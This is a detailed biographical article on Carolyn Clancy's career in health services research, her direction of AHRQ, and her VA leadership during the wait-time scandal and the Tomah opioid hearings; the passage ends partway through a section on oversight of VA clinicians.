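# Carolyn Clancy: a career in health care quality research, veterans' health care and medical AI

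## Training as a physician and health services researcher

Carolyn Clancy is an American general internist and health services researcher who worked in the federal government for more than three decades. From 2003 to 2013 she directed the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), the US health department agency that funds research on the quality, safety and effectiveness of care. She then held senior posts in the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). In the last of these, she led the department's research and received questions from Congress about artificial intelligence in 2024.

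Health services research is the study of how care is organised, delivered and paid for, and of its results for patients. After a drug trial has shown that beta blockers reduce deaths after a heart attack, health services researchers can study questions the trial cannot answer, such as how many heart attack patients get the drug, why others do not, and whether a change in hospital routine would reach them. AHRQ's March 2000 fact sheet *What is outcomes research?* lists beta blockers among several proven treatments that many eligible patients were not getting.

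*What is Happening at AHRQ?* (2026), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, roughly distinguishes AHRQ's work from that of two related organisations. In its account, the National Institutes of Health mostly study organ systems and the treatment of disease. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a separate funder, mostly pays for studies that compare treatments. AHRQ works on how to turn existing medical knowledge into changes in everyday care.

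### Medical school to the Virginia clinic

*Carolyn Clancy, M.D., MACP*, a VA biography hosted by the American Medical Association, gives the fullest record of Clancy's training. Clancy earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and chemistry at Boston College in 1975 and a medical degree at the University of Massachusetts in 1979, then trained in internal medicine at Worcester Memorial Hospital until 1982. Clancy then spent two years at the University of Pennsylvania on a Kaiser Family Foundation fellowship in general internal medicine, the branch of adult medicine that deals with the whole patient instead of a single organ.

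From 1984 to 1990 Clancy was an assistant professor at the Medical College of Virginia in Richmond and ran its Medical Clinic, according to the health department's *Biography of Carolyn M. Clancy, M.D.* *Carolyn Clancy MD*, a profile from the American Medical Informatics Association, dates the start of the Virginia post to 1983, which would overlap with the fellowship. Clancy also took a Stanford programme in clinical teaching in 1988 and an intensive bioethics course at Georgetown in 1989.

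During her years in Virginia, Clancy studied how to get more hospital patients vaccinated against pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia. A hospital stay is a convenient time to vaccinate people at high risk, but doctors at the teaching hospital almost never did. *A strategy to improve the utilization of pneumococcal vaccine* (Clancy, Gelfman and Poses, 1992) tested an inexpensive reminder in the hospital's computer system that appeared before patients went home. Among all patients on the medical services with at least one reason to get the vaccine, 16 of 474 (3.4%) received it in the three months before the change, and 244 of 539 (45%) received it in the three months after.

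The study had no comparison group, so its results would also reflect anything else that changed between the two periods, such as a new batch of residents or a talk by an enthusiastic colleague. But coincidence is unlikely to explain a thirteenfold rise, and a later study with a control group makes that explanation even less plausible. In 2001 Dexter, Perkins and colleagues reported that doctors ordered pneumococcal vaccine for 35.8% of eligible hospital patients when a computer prompted them, compared with 0.8% in the control group. The difference was much smaller for aspirin at discharge, with orders at 36.4% with prompts and 27.6% without. One plausible explanation is that reminders work better when doctors have not thought about a treatment than when they have considered it and decided against it.

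With the reminder in place, more than half of the eligible patients in Clancy's study still went home without the vaccine. Only 32.3% of cancer patients received it, compared with 49.3% of patients without cancer. Patients under cancer specialists and cardiologists were also less likely to be vaccinated than the rest. Clancy and colleagues concluded that further gains would need measures aimed at particular diagnoses and specialties. They counted vaccinations rather than cases of pneumonia, so the benefit to patients has to be inferred from other researchers' evidence that the vaccine works. AMIA describes this as Clancy's first informatics project. It is an early example of software prompting clinicians who remain free to ignore it, a subject that later sections return to.

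AHRQ's *Biography* (2005) lists women's health, primary care, access to care and the effect of financial incentives on physicians' decisions among Clancy's main research interests. In 1993, Clancy published a study with Peter Franks and Marthe Gold that followed a national sample of adults and found that the uninsured had a 25% higher risk of death than the privately insured. *Health insurance and mortality in US adults* (2009) built on this result with newer survey data on people aged 17 to 64 and again found higher mortality among the uninsured.

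Neither study could assign insurance at random, which matters more here than it did for the vaccine. People without insurance tend to be poorer, and some lack it because illness has cost them a job. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Other researchers have since made the case for a causal effect much stronger by using different data and study designs. An Annual Reviews article, quoted at length by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance, concludes that coverage reduces mortality. The effect generally appears soon after people gain coverage, grows with time, and tends to be strongest in children and in middle-aged or older adults. So the 1993 study was right about the direction of the effect, but its 25% figure should not be read as the size of the effect.

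### Outcomes research

In 1990 Clancy joined the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, which Congress renamed AHRQ in 1999. She first directed its Center for Primary Care Research, where she helped set up a federal fellowship in primary care policy. In 1997 she became director of the Center for Outcomes and Effectiveness Research. When AHRQ announced her appointment as agency director in 2003, it described this centre's job as conducting and supporting studies of how well diagnostic, therapeutic and preventive services work and what happens to patients. She continued to see patients until 2003, according to Credentialing Resource Center's *AHRQ's Clancy to take position at VA* (2013).

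Outcomes research began with the discovery that surgeons performed common operations, such as hysterectomy and hernia repair, much more often in some areas than in others. Many studies in the early 1980s found this pattern even where the underlying diseases were equally common. If surgeons in one town operate twice as often as surgeons in the next, on populations that are equally ill, then either some patients in the first town are having operations they don't need, or some in the second are going without operations they do need. Finding out which requires knowing how the patients fared, and for many procedures nobody had studied that.

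In *Outcomes Research*, published in *Science* in October 1998, Clancy and John Eisenberg define the field as the study of the end results of health services, taking patients' experiences, preferences and values into account. Eisenberg headed the agency at the time, but the two did not write on its behalf. Considering the patient's perspective was new. Doctors had traditionally judged success by deaths, events such as strokes, and measurements such as blood pressure. Outcomes researchers added patients' symptoms, their ability to get through the day (one standard question is whether the person can walk a block), their satisfaction with care, and how much they value a given state of health.

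Benign enlargement of the prostate shows why the additions matter. Doctors deciding whether to treat it relied most often on the rate of urine flow. AHRQ-funded researchers found that this rate was almost unrelated to men's symptoms, and that men with identical symptoms often disagreed about how much the symptoms bothered them. This work led to a short questionnaire, the symptom index, which more than 80% of practising urologists were using by 1998. For breast cancer, removing the breast and sparing it reduce deaths equally well, so the choice depends on how the woman herself values the two results.

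Clancy and Eisenberg acknowledged that such things are difficult to measure. A general health questionnaire allows comparison across many conditions but can miss the change that matters most in one of them, so cataract researchers wrote their own, with questions about reading small print and driving at night. A single number that combines length and quality of life, such as the quality-adjusted life year, is useful for dividing a budget. But using it assumes that quality of life can be measured accurately and that a community's preferences can stand in for an individual's. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with the breast cancer example.

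The hardest and longest-lasting of these problems is how to compare hospitals fairly. A hospital ranked by its raw death rate can improve its position by turning away the sickest patients. The usual correction is a predictive model, a statistical or machine-learning tool that estimates a patient's risk of a future event from recorded data. If 6 of a hospital's 100 patients die when the model predicted 8 deaths based on how ill they were on arrival, that hospital has done better than one where 4 died and the model predicted 3. The comparison therefore depends on the model's accuracy. Clancy and Eisenberg warned that researchers had not tested many of their measures in diverse populations, and called for better ways to account for race, age, sex, culture and income.

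Some of the agency's projects produced tools that went directly into clinical use. One group of researchers followed patients with pneumonia and worked out how doctors could tell which of them were safe to treat at home. Home treatment costs Medicare less, and many patients prefer it. Another tool helped doctors identify which patients with suspected heart attacks would benefit from clot-dissolving drugs.

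*Outcomes research* (1994), a paper in the journal *Inquiry*, noted that some observers already doubted the field would achieve what it promised, despite a decade of rapid growth. Four years later Clancy and Eisenberg conceded that, with a few exceptions, clinicians were not using the new measures in daily practice. They expected that once ordinary clinics had good electronic record systems, doctors could collect patients' reports as routinely as they measured blood pressure, and patients could find out how people like themselves had fared.

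### A research funder and a health system

AHRQ funds studies and publishes their findings, but it does not treat patients, and because it does not regulate, it cannot make hospitals act on those findings. Clancy next went to the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the part of the VA that runs its hospitals and clinics, which is led by an Under Secretary for Health. According to the VA biography, VHA has more than 9 million enrolled veterans and an annual budget of $68 billion. *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency* (Allen, 2026) reports that Congress gave AHRQ $345 million for the 2026 fiscal year. VHA's budget is therefore roughly 200 times as large, though the two figures come from different years. The head of VHA can give orders and has to answer for the results, whereas a director of AHRQ has to persuade.

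The two are not entirely separate, because VHA also does research. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Office of Research & Development* (2026) supports studies at more than 115 VA facilities, and nearly 80% of the researchers also treat patients, so a finding may affect care at the same facility where it was made.

AHRQ is much diminished since Clancy joined it. Allen found that by July 2026 it had spent less than $15 million of that year's money on grants, had made no new ones for over a year, and had lost about three quarters of its staff. *The Research Was Working. Then AHRQ Funding Stopped* (2026), from AcademyHealth, the field's professional society, reports that the agency began terminating at least 150 research and training grants on 15 July. AHRQ's director, Roger Klein, sees the Trump-era changes as a return to the agency's core mission. In an article that AHRQ (2026) summarised,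 he and a colleague argued that a long tradition of usable evidence had broken down after 2015 under a new focus on equity. Their criticism does not cover Clancy's years at the agency, which came earlier. Senators want the grants to continue. AcademyHealth's *Senate Appropriations Bill Supports AHRQ and USPSTF* (2026) describes a committee proposal of about $330 million for fiscal 2027, with instructions to keep a working grant programme, though much of that guidance is not binding.

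### Posts and dates

Clancy's VA titles are similar, and short biographies tend to mix them up. Research!America's *Carolyn Clancy, MD* puts the Organizational Excellence post in 2013–2014, two years too early. It also places her time as Acting Deputy Secretary before the research post that began in 2018, as does the opening text of the VA biography. The chronology at the end of the VA biography dates the acting post to 2021, and the Society for Women's Health Research's *Carolyn Clancy, MD* says it began on 20 January 2021. The table uses the chronology for 2003 onwards and the health department's biographies for earlier years.

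| Dates | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1990 | Assistant professor; director of the Medical Clinic | Medical College of Virginia |
| 1990–1997 | Research posts, including director of the Center for Primary Care Research | AHRQ (under its earlier name) |
| 1997–2002 | Director, Center for Outcomes and Effectiveness Research | AHRQ |
| March 2002–February 2003 | Acting director | AHRQ |
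| 2003–2013 | Director | AHRQ |
| 2013–2014 | Assistant Deputy Under Secretary for Health for Quality, Safety and Value | VHA |
| 2014–2015 | Interim Under Secretary for Health | VHA |
| 2015 | Chief Medical Officer | VHA |
| 2015–2017 | Deputy Under Secretary for Health for Organizational Excellence | VHA |
| 2017–2018 | Executive in Charge | VHA |
| From July 2018 | Assistant Under Secretary for Health for Discovery, Education and Affiliate Networks | VHA |
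| 2021 | Acting Deputy Secretary, during the post above | VA |

Clancy received the William B. Graham Prize for Health Services Research in 2009, according to UT San Antonio's *Carolyn M. Clancy, MD*, and the American Hospital Association (AHA) chose her for its 2026 Award of Honor. She had already retired when the AHA announced the award, ahead of a ceremony in April 2026.

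## Directing federal research on quality and safety, 2003–2013

Clancy became director on 5 February 2003, according to her 2010 AHRQ biography. Much of the next ten years went to measuring the quality of care, making care safer, using computers in care, and comparing treatments. Measurement came first because Congress had ordered it. The 1999 law that gave AHRQ its name also required one annual report on the quality of American health care and another on disparities in it.

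### Measuring quality

Clancy (2009), in *Statement of Carolyn Clancy*, told a Senate subcommittee that quality means getting the right care to the right patient at the right time, every time. She divided it into structure, process and outcome. In breast cancer screening, structure includes whether the mammography machine is modern and well maintained. Process is whether a woman at risk had a mammogram. Outcome is what happened to patients, including death rates adjusted for how ill they were at the start.

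The process of care is usually the easiest aspect of quality to count, but it can improve without much visible benefit to patients. Clancy gave diabetes as an example. Many more patients were getting the right tests, but their near-term outcomes had not improved significantly, partly because controlling diabetes takes sustained effort outside the clinic.

AHRQ's *National Healthcare Quality Report*, first released in December 2003, covered seven conditions, including cancer, diabetes and heart disease, as well as maternal and child health, nursing homes and patient safety. By 2009 it drew more than 100 measures from existing public and private data. On these measures, quality improved slowly, by an average of 1.5% a year between 2000 and 2005, and safety by only 1%. Recommended care after a heart attack improved much faster, by more than 15% between 2002 and 2006.

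Clancy conceded that national averages cannot replace what patients and clinicians see every day. She also relayed physicians' complaint that some measures might discourage them from taking sicker patients, a long-standing problem in comparing hospitals fairly. She wanted better information rather than simply more measures. Payers, accreditors and states were all asking hospitals for different figures, and she wanted them to agree on one set.

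### The rewritten disparities report

AHRQ sent the first disparities report to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for routine review in July 2003. HHS released it on 22 December, and within weeks Democratic staff in the House had obtained an earlier draft of its executive summary. *Changes to the National Healthcare Disparities Report* (2004), by the minority staff of the House Committee on Government Reform, compares the two versions.

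| | Scientists' draft, June 2003 | Released version, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Main finding | Disparities are "national problems" and "pervasive" | "Some" differences exist; most Americans receive exceptional care |
| The word "disparity" in the key findings | Over 30 uses, with a definition | Two uses, no definition |
| Costs | Lost productivity, needless disability, early death | None; examples of minority groups doing better |
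| Examples | Late-stage cancer diagnosis, HIV deaths, poorer heart attack care | Fewer cholesterol checks |

The released summary included the good news that American Indians and Alaska Natives had a lower death rate from cancer, but left out figures from a later chapter of the same report on people served by the Indian Health Service. Men in this group could expect to live six years less than the average American man, and the group's death rate from diabetes was 318% higher than the national rate.

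At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing (2004), HHS Secretary Tommy Thompson called the changes a mistake, blamed "some individuals" who had wanted to be more positive, and promised to release the original. But Bloche (2004), citing department sources and internal correspondence, wrote in *Erasing Racial Data Erased Report's Truth* that Thompson had twice refused to approve versions containing the findings on race. Bloche was hardly neutral, since he had sat on the Institute of Medicine panel whose conclusions were at stake, and his sources were anonymous. Still, two rounds of ordered rewrites are hard to reconcile with a few staff acting on their own.

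Clancy at first defended the released version. She told Robeznieks (2004), in *Politics charged in disparities report*, that nobody had altered the data and that no summary could cover 300 measures. Steinbrook (2004), in *Disparities in Health Care*, confirms that the tables were essentially unchanged, though the rest of the report differed markedly. But the critics were complaining about the summary, and lack of space does not explain why the cholesterol checks were added to it and the cancer diagnoses removed.

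At Thompson's request, Clancy issued the July draft as the final report on 23 February 2004, keeping technical corrections to the tables. In *Letter from Director Carolyn Clancy on the National Healthcare Disparities Report*, Clancy (2004) wrote that she had "concurred" with the earlier changes and that AHRQ staff were among the many people who made them. She therefore took part in the rewrite, though it is unclear from the letter how freely she agreed.

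The rewriters did have an argument, since Black and Hispanic Americans have lower incomes and worse insurance on average, and the draft had not shown that race mattered apart from these. An essay from the Hoover Institution adds geography as another possible explanation. Suppose every patient in one city gets poor care and every patient in another gets excellent care. If Black patients are more likely to live in the first city, national figures will show a racial gap even if no doctor is prejudiced. The essay cites research in which very small newborns, both Black and white, were 30% more likely to die within 28 days if they were born at hospitals serving mostly minorities.

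Bloche replied that his panel had reviewed many studies that accounted for income, education and insurance, and that race still mattered. Congress had also asked about disparities by both race and class, regardless of cause, which seems decisive. The cause of the gap matters a great deal for how to close it, but a baby born in a worse hospital is worse off whatever the cause. The draft had also defined "disparity" as the condition of being unequal, without alleging prejudice.

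Alan Nelson, who had chaired the Institute of Medicine panel, thought the dispute mattered little because even the December version treated disparities as a problem. Clancy became blunter over time, telling the Senate in 2009 that more than 60% of the disparities in quality measures had stayed the same or worsened for black, Asian and poor Americans.

### Patient safety and confidential reporting

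Patient safety means preventing harm caused by medical care, such as a wrong dose or an infection caught in hospital. It became a political issue in 1999, when the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 Americans a year.

In June 2005, Clancy told a House subcommittee that the traditional "name, blame, and shame" response encouraged staff to hide mistakes, which could put the next patient at greater risk (Clancy, 2005, *Patient Safety Activities at the Department of Health and Human Services*). The administration wanted a law that would let people report errors without fear of litigation.

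President Bush signed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act seven weeks later, on 29 July. The act lets hospitals voluntarily report their errors to a patient safety organisation, an outside body listed by AHRQ that looks for patterns across many hospitals. Material a hospital prepares for this purpose is confidential and legally privileged, so a patient suing for malpractice generally cannot obtain it. This protection does not cover the patient's ordinary medical record.

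A drawback of the arrangement is that the public cannot see the reports either. It also depends on hospitals being able to learn from their errors, and many had little practice. Clancy described one state where most hospitals, excluding a large one with an active safety programme, completed only four analyses a year of what had caused errors.

Clancy also warned that reported errors would rise at first, and said this would be a sign of success. She was probably right, but that makes the number of reports a poor measure of safety, since a rise could come from more honest reporting or from more mistakes. Finding out whether patients are safer requires counting the harm itself.

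### Catheter infections in Michigan

The best-known safety project that AHRQ funded counted bloodstream infections from catheters in Michigan intensive care units. Patients in intensive care often have a catheter in a large vein to deliver drugs and fluids, and bacteria can follow it into the blood. *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, a later follow-up, puts the annual number of these infections in American intensive care units at about 82,000, with up to 28,000 deaths and a cost of about $45,000 per infection.

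Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues asked Michigan units to do five things:

- wash hands before inserting a catheter
- cover the patient with a full sterile drape, and wear cap, mask, gown and gloves
- clean the skin with chlorhexidine
- avoid the groin as an insertion site where possible
- take out catheters that the patient no longer needs

Doctors already knew these steps, and the project added a way to make sure they followed them. Staff worked from a checklist, kept the supplies together on a cart, and heard regularly how many infections their unit had. A nurse who saw a doctor skip a step could stop the procedure unless it was an emergency.

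Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006) reported the results in *An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU*. Of the 108 units that agreed to take part, 103 reported data, covering 375,757 catheter-days (one patient with a catheter for one day). The median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

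The fall in the mean infection rate is better evidence than the famous median of zero. An average unit in the study had about 570 catheter-days a quarter. At the original median rate, it would expect one or two infections a quarter and, by chance alone, would have none in about one quarter out of five. The fall in the mean is much harder to explain by chance. The mean fell by 82%, while AHRQ's *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections* gives a 66% reduction, the estimate from the study's statistical model. Clancy later used a more cautious figure of at least 45%.

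The study had no comparison group, a weakness it shared with Clancy's own vaccine study in Virginia. Units volunteered and reported their own infections. Pronovost told American Medical News (2007) that the greater attention to infections, rather than the specific steps, might have produced the result. The editorial published with the study recommended the five steps anyway because they cost so little. That is reasonable advice for a single hospital, but the uncertainty matters more for a national programme, because a hospital that copies the checklist without the feedback and the nurses' authority may be leaving out what reduced infections.

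AHRQ expanded the work without waiting for a controlled trial. By June 2005, while the Michigan project was still under way, the Hopkins team was also working with 30 units in New Jersey and 45 in Maryland. In *Written Testimony*, Clancy (2011) told the Senate that Michigan had sustained its reductions in infections for more than five years, and that 22 states in a national programme were seeing similar ones. Similar results in so many states make it very unlikely that Michigan's were due to chance, but they don't rule out a general decline in infections that would have happened without the programme.

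According to the same testimony, government inspectors had found that one in seven hospitalized Medicare patients suffered serious harm from their care, and that almost half of these events were preventable.

### Health information technology

Health information technology covers electronic patient records, electronic prescribing, and software that prompts clinicians as they work. In April 2004 President Bush called for most Americans to have electronic records within ten years. In *Health Information Technology Activities at the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality*, Clancy (2005) reported that AHRQ's part in this work included 108 grants and contracts in fiscal 2004, worth $139 million over five years, in 43 states. More than half of the projects were in rural and small hospitals and clinics.

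Some of the benefits Clancy listed are close to common sense. A typed prescription is legible, and a computer can check it against the patient's other drugs. Others came from research. One AHRQ grantee had found that computer reminders cut the cost of tests ordered for hospital patients by about 10%. Another had developed software to help emergency staff tell a heart attack from something like indigestion, and at least two manufacturers built it into their electrocardiogram machines. The software's potential savings were forecast at $720 million a year.

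But Clancy also told the senators that some designers had built systems that physicians refused to use. AHRQ was paying researchers to watch clinicians at work and find out why they accepted some technologies and sabotaged others. A year later, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Health Information Technology*, Clancy (2006) wrote that buying a system did not guarantee savings and that a badly designed one could cause new medical errors. She added that hospitals would see meaningful improvement only if they also changed how they worked.

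This was a fair reading of limited evidence. Clancy cited studies in which targeted programmes had cut harm from drugs by as much as 70 to 80%, but technology accounted for only part of that reduction. An AHRQ-funded review had found better care in large organisations that used health IT, but no evidence either way for small ones. That gap was a good reason to give so many of the grants to small hospitals and clinics. AHRQ was also funding an evaluation of the health system Kaiser's $3 billion investment in electronic records, on terms that would make the findings public. At the VA, Clancy would again face the question of whether a tool that works for its developers also works elsewhere, this time with AI.

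### Comparative effectiveness research

Comparative effectiveness research compares treatments already in use to find which works best for which patients. A drug company can often get a new drug approved by showing that it works better than a placebo, but that result gives doctors little evidence of whether it works better than an older drug. The field grew out of outcomes research, and AHRQ had been doing such research under the Medicare drug law of 2003.

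In February 2009, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the stimulus law passed during the financial crisis, set aside $1.1 billion for comparative effectiveness research. AHRQ received $300 million, the National Institutes of Health $400 million, and the health secretary $400 million to allocate.

Opponents feared that this would lead to rationing. If the government found that an expensive treatment was on average no better than a cheap one, Medicare and private insurers could refuse to pay for the expensive one, even for the minority of patients who needed it. Britain already had a public body, NICE, that weighed the cost of treatments against their benefits to decide what its health service should provide.

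Clancy addressed the question of who decides in her March 2009 testimony, though she did not use the word "rationing". She said the answer would come from "patients and all stakeholders in health care". The government would pay for the research and share the results, and others would decide how to use them. She also said the research was meant to find what works best for *which* patients, which partly addresses the concern about averages. She cited research from Dartmouth showing that care was often worse in the areas where Medicare spent the most, so spending less would not necessarily harm anyone.

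This accurately described AHRQ, which could not tell Medicare what to cover. It was less convincing as a promise about the future, because "all stakeholders" includes insurers, and AHRQ had no control over what they did with published findings. Clancy also acknowledged that cost mattered. In the same testimony she spoke of publicising which treatments work best "and at what cost". She left the strongest reply to the critics mostly implicit, which is that insurers already refuse to pay for some things, and it is better that they base those decisions on evidence.

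When Congress created the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute in 2010, it responded to the fear by barring the institute from using a cost per quality-adjusted life year as a threshold for recommending care.

AHRQ remained a target, and in July 2012 a House appropriations subcommittee approved a spending bill that would have abolished it. According to KFF Health News' *What's Lost*, some Republicans thought the agency duplicated the National Institutes of Health, and some doctors thought it meddled in their practices. The bill never became law. In March 2013 Clancy told the same subcommittee that the agency's role was "important and unique" and pointed out that Congress had assigned it in 1999 (Clancy, 2013, *AHRQ Congressional Testimony*). She left for the VA later that year.

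### AHRQ since 2025

The Trump administration has since done much of what the 2012 bill proposed, without abolishing the agency. KFF Health News reported that about half of AHRQ's 300 staff resigned in early 2025 and that the administration fired another 111 on 1 April. According to FABBS, AHRQ then released no funds between September 2025 and March 2026, and later that March cancelled all its open grant competitions. Kobus-McAllister's *AHRQ Grant Cancellations Escalate Fears Over Future of U.S. Health Services Research* cites AcademyHealth's estimate that the research awards cancelled so far are worth more than $200 million. Stephen Parente, a health economist in the first Trump administration, told KFF Health News that others could do much of AHRQ's work, though he regretted losing its measured and thoughtful research culture. In the article that AHRQ summarised, AHRQ's director, Roger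 Klein, defends the changes as correcting a focus on equity that he says began after 2015. AHRQ may well have given equity more weight after that date, but it had been reporting on disparities since 2003 because the law required it to.

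## Accountability for veterans' care, 2013–2021

As head of AHRQ, Clancy could tell Congress that hospitals harmed too many patients, but she did not run any hospitals. In August 2013 she moved to VHA, which ran its own hospitals, as assistant deputy under secretary for quality, safety and value. Within a year, a scandal over waiting times had forced out the officials above her, and she was in charge of the whole system of about 170 hospitals.

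### The waiting-list scandal

VHA wanted patients to get an appointment within 14 days. For an established patient, VHA measured the wait from the "desired date", the day the patient wanted to be seen, which a clerk entered. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) explains how clerks got round the target. A clerk would find the next open appointment, perhaps six weeks away, and ask the veteran whether it was acceptable. The clerk then backed out of the scheduling program and entered that appointment's date as the desired date, so the computer showed a wait of zero days instead of six weeks.

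At the Phoenix VA, where the scandal broke, the official wait for new patients began only when a clerk created the appointment. Clerks could shorten it by delaying that step, and some kept printouts of patients' details in their desks for days or weeks. In July 2013 an analyst there complained that veterans were waiting 6 to 20 weeks for anyone to create an appointment, which might then be only 14 days away.

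The Phoenix director claimed that 50% of new patients got a primary care appointment within 14 days, based on figures for August 2013. The inspector general's staff checked a sample from the same month, measuring the wait from the earliest sign that the patient wanted care, and estimated 16%. Even that estimate overstates how promptly the hospital saw new patients, because it leaves out everyone who was still waiting. About 1,400 veterans were on the official waiting list in April 2014, and investigators found more than 3,500 others who were waiting but not on it.

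A whistleblower had alleged that 40 veterans died while waiting. Investigators found 40 patients who had died while on the waiting list, but some patients on any long waiting list will die of causes that an earlier appointment could not have prevented. Investigators reviewed 3,409 patients and identified 28 with clinically significant delays in care, six of whom had died. They could not say conclusively that late or poor care had caused the deaths.

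Scheduling problems like those in Phoenix were common. In a VHA audit of hospitals and clinics across the country, 13% of scheduling staff said someone had told them to enter a different date from the one the veteran had requested, and 76% of facilities had at least one employee who reported this. The audit concluded that the 14-day target was unattainable because VHA did not have enough appointments to meet demand. VHA's own ethics centre had warned managers in 2007 that unattainable goals "invite employees to game the system".

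The false wait-time figures resulted from a flawed system of measurement as well as dishonesty. VHA relied on staff to report the figures by which it judged them, and at Phoenix some doctors' pay depended partly on how soon they had appointments available. The false figures kept officials who could have acted from seeing that VHA needed more doctors or more care from outside providers.

Clancy bears little of the blame. A headquarters memo had listed many of the tricks in April 2010, and the inspector general had published 20 reports on waiting times and access since 2005. In May 2013, after hospital directors objected to certifying that they followed the scheduling rules, VHA's operations chief waived the requirement for that year. All of this happened before she arrived. She held a senior quality post during the last months of the falsification, but the operations office was responsible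 for compliance with the scheduling rules.

### Interim Under Secretary

Under Secretary for Health Robert Petzel and VA Secretary Eric Shinseki resigned in May 2014. According to Wasko, in *VA reshuffling leadership team*, acting Secretary Sloan Gibson chose Clancy to take over VHA in July and gave her the job of "getting veterans off of wait lists and in to see their doctors".

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) announced that by 15 August it had cut the number of veterans on the electronic waiting list by 57%. A separate list of newly enrolled veterans who had asked for an appointment had fallen from 63,869 on 1 June to 1,717. Clancy had been in charge for only about six weeks by then, and the second count began a month before she took over. Both figures also count names on lists, and it had just become clear at Phoenix that a list can shrink without more patients seeing a doctor.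 The 2,300 appointments that VA had scheduled at Phoenix since 15 May are somewhat better evidence of improvement.

The most important change to the incentives came from Gibson, who removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts.

### Opioids at Tomah

As interim Under Secretary, Clancy faced her hardest questions at a joint House and Senate hearing on 30 March 2015 in Tomah, a small Wisconsin town with a VA hospital. The U.S. Congress transcript includes testimony from the family of Jason Simcakoski, a former Marine who had died of drug toxicity the previous August. His widow said he had no chronic pain and had first gone to Tomah because he was addicted to pain medication. Noelle Johnson, a pharmacist who had refused to fill some prescriptions at Tomah and lost her job there, said his drugs included two benzodiazepines (sedatives such as Valium) and tramadol, an opioid. Taking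 opioids and benzodiazepines together can be fatal because both can slow breathing.

The inspector general's office had already investigated Tomah for two years. It closed the case in March 2014 without publishing a report because it could not substantiate the main allegations. John Daigh, the official responsible, told the hearing that he had trusted VA managers to fix the problems his staff did find, and that they had not. He also said that Tomah's clinicians followed the opioid guidelines no better than the rest of VHA, which followed them badly. Military Times (2015) reported that only 10% of Tomah's patients had received the recommended drug testing, but in the transcript Daigh gives 10% as a national figure for veterans with both chronic pain and a substance use disorder.

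In *Statement of Carolyn Clancy, M.D*, Clancy (2015) described VA's actions since January. On January 15, VA stopped a physician and a nurse practitioner from treating patients or prescribing. On January 23, Clancy sent in a team of specialists, who found unsafe prescribing and an apparent "culture of fear" that had compromised care. An outside company began a second review in March.

Congressman Sean Duffy objected that VA still employed the physician and was still paying another clinician who, he said, had prescribed the drugs that killed Simcakoski. Clancy replied that if VA rushed the process, a good lawyer might force it to keep a clinician it had doubts about, and taxpayers would go on paying. That is a fair point about dismissals in general, but VA had already had a chance to act on the physician. Another veteran in his care had died of drug toxicity in 2007, and VA had settled a malpractice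 claim. Reviewers then decided that the physician had not met the standard of care, so VA should have reported him to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record that hospitals check before they take on a doctor. Clancy explained that VA never reported him because he had appealed successfully.

Clancy told the hearing that she had not looked at Simcakoski's records. After two congressmen asked her to, she promised she would.

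She also gave Congress national figures from the Opioid Safety Initiative, a VHA programme to track and reduce risky prescribing.

| VHA patients | July–September 2012 | October–December 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving any opioid | 679,376 | 587,762 | −13% |
| Receiving an opioid and a benzodiazepine | 122,633 | 93,352 | −24% |
| Receiving the equivalent of 100 mg or more of morphine a day | 59,499 | 49,356 | −17% |
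| On opioids and given a urine drug screen | 160,601 | 231,856 | +44% |

Prescribing clearly became more cautious, but other people deserve most of the credit. VHA chartered the initiative in 2012 and extended it nationwide in 2013, and Clancy led VHA for only the last two of the ten quarters. Her own contribution was to make the requirements stricter. She told the hearing that VHA had "encouraged" clinicians to follow its opioid protocol and was now making it mandatory. She had also just ordered every hospital to coach clinicians on their own patients' prescriptions. A new tool in the electronic record showed primary care doctors each patient's dose, other risky drugs and missing tests.

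The figures measure prescriptions and tests, not whether patients were safer or in less pain. A doctor could improve them by abruptly ending a dependent patient's prescription, causing withdrawal. Congressman Tim Walz said veterans were calling his office about this. Clancy answered that VA discouraged sudden stops and was using the new tool to check that clinicians were not making them to improve their reports. It was the right thing to check after Phoenix, where nobody in charge had acted on similar warnings.

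Clancy also called criticism from staff and families a "gift", and said VA had not valued it enough. Ten years earlier, she had made much the same argument about reporting medical errors. But she could not say how many cases of retaliation VA was investigating. Johnson had lost her job a few weeks before the end of her first year, when she would have begun to gain some protection from dismissal. Clancy admitted that she had not previously seen this gap in protection as a serious weakness in the system.

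### Organizational Excellence

Later in 2015, after briefly serving as chief medical officer, Clancy became Deputy Under Secretary for Health for Organizational Excellence. The VA biography hosted by the American Medical Association lists the job's responsibilities as performance, quality, safety, risk management, systems engineering, auditing, oversight, ethics and accreditation. Executive Gov's *Profile* gives the size of her staff as more than 700.

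VHA's oversight of individual doctors had three levels. Each hospital had to investigate concerns about its own clinicians and report serious cases to outside bodies. One of 18 regional networks was supposed to audit the hospital's work. Headquarters wrote the policies and supplied a standard audit tool. VHA therefore relied on the networks to notice when a hospital had failed to act.

*VA Health Care* (2017), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined reviews of doctors' and dentists' care at five VA hospitals. GAO staff interviewed officials and read the minutes of the committees that oversee doctors' right to practise at each hospital. They found 148 doctors and dentists whose care had required a review between October 2013 and March 2017, then requested the documentation of those reviews.

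The hospitals could not document almost half of the reviews. In 21 cases, officials confirmed that a required period of monitoring never took place. Reviews of 16 clinicians started more than three months late. At one hospital, department heads waited between 4 and 13 months for instructions to review 14 clinicians, three of whom had at least one more questionable case in the meantime. Another hospital reviewed two clinicians only when GAO asked for the records, about three and a half years after its committee had requested the reviews.

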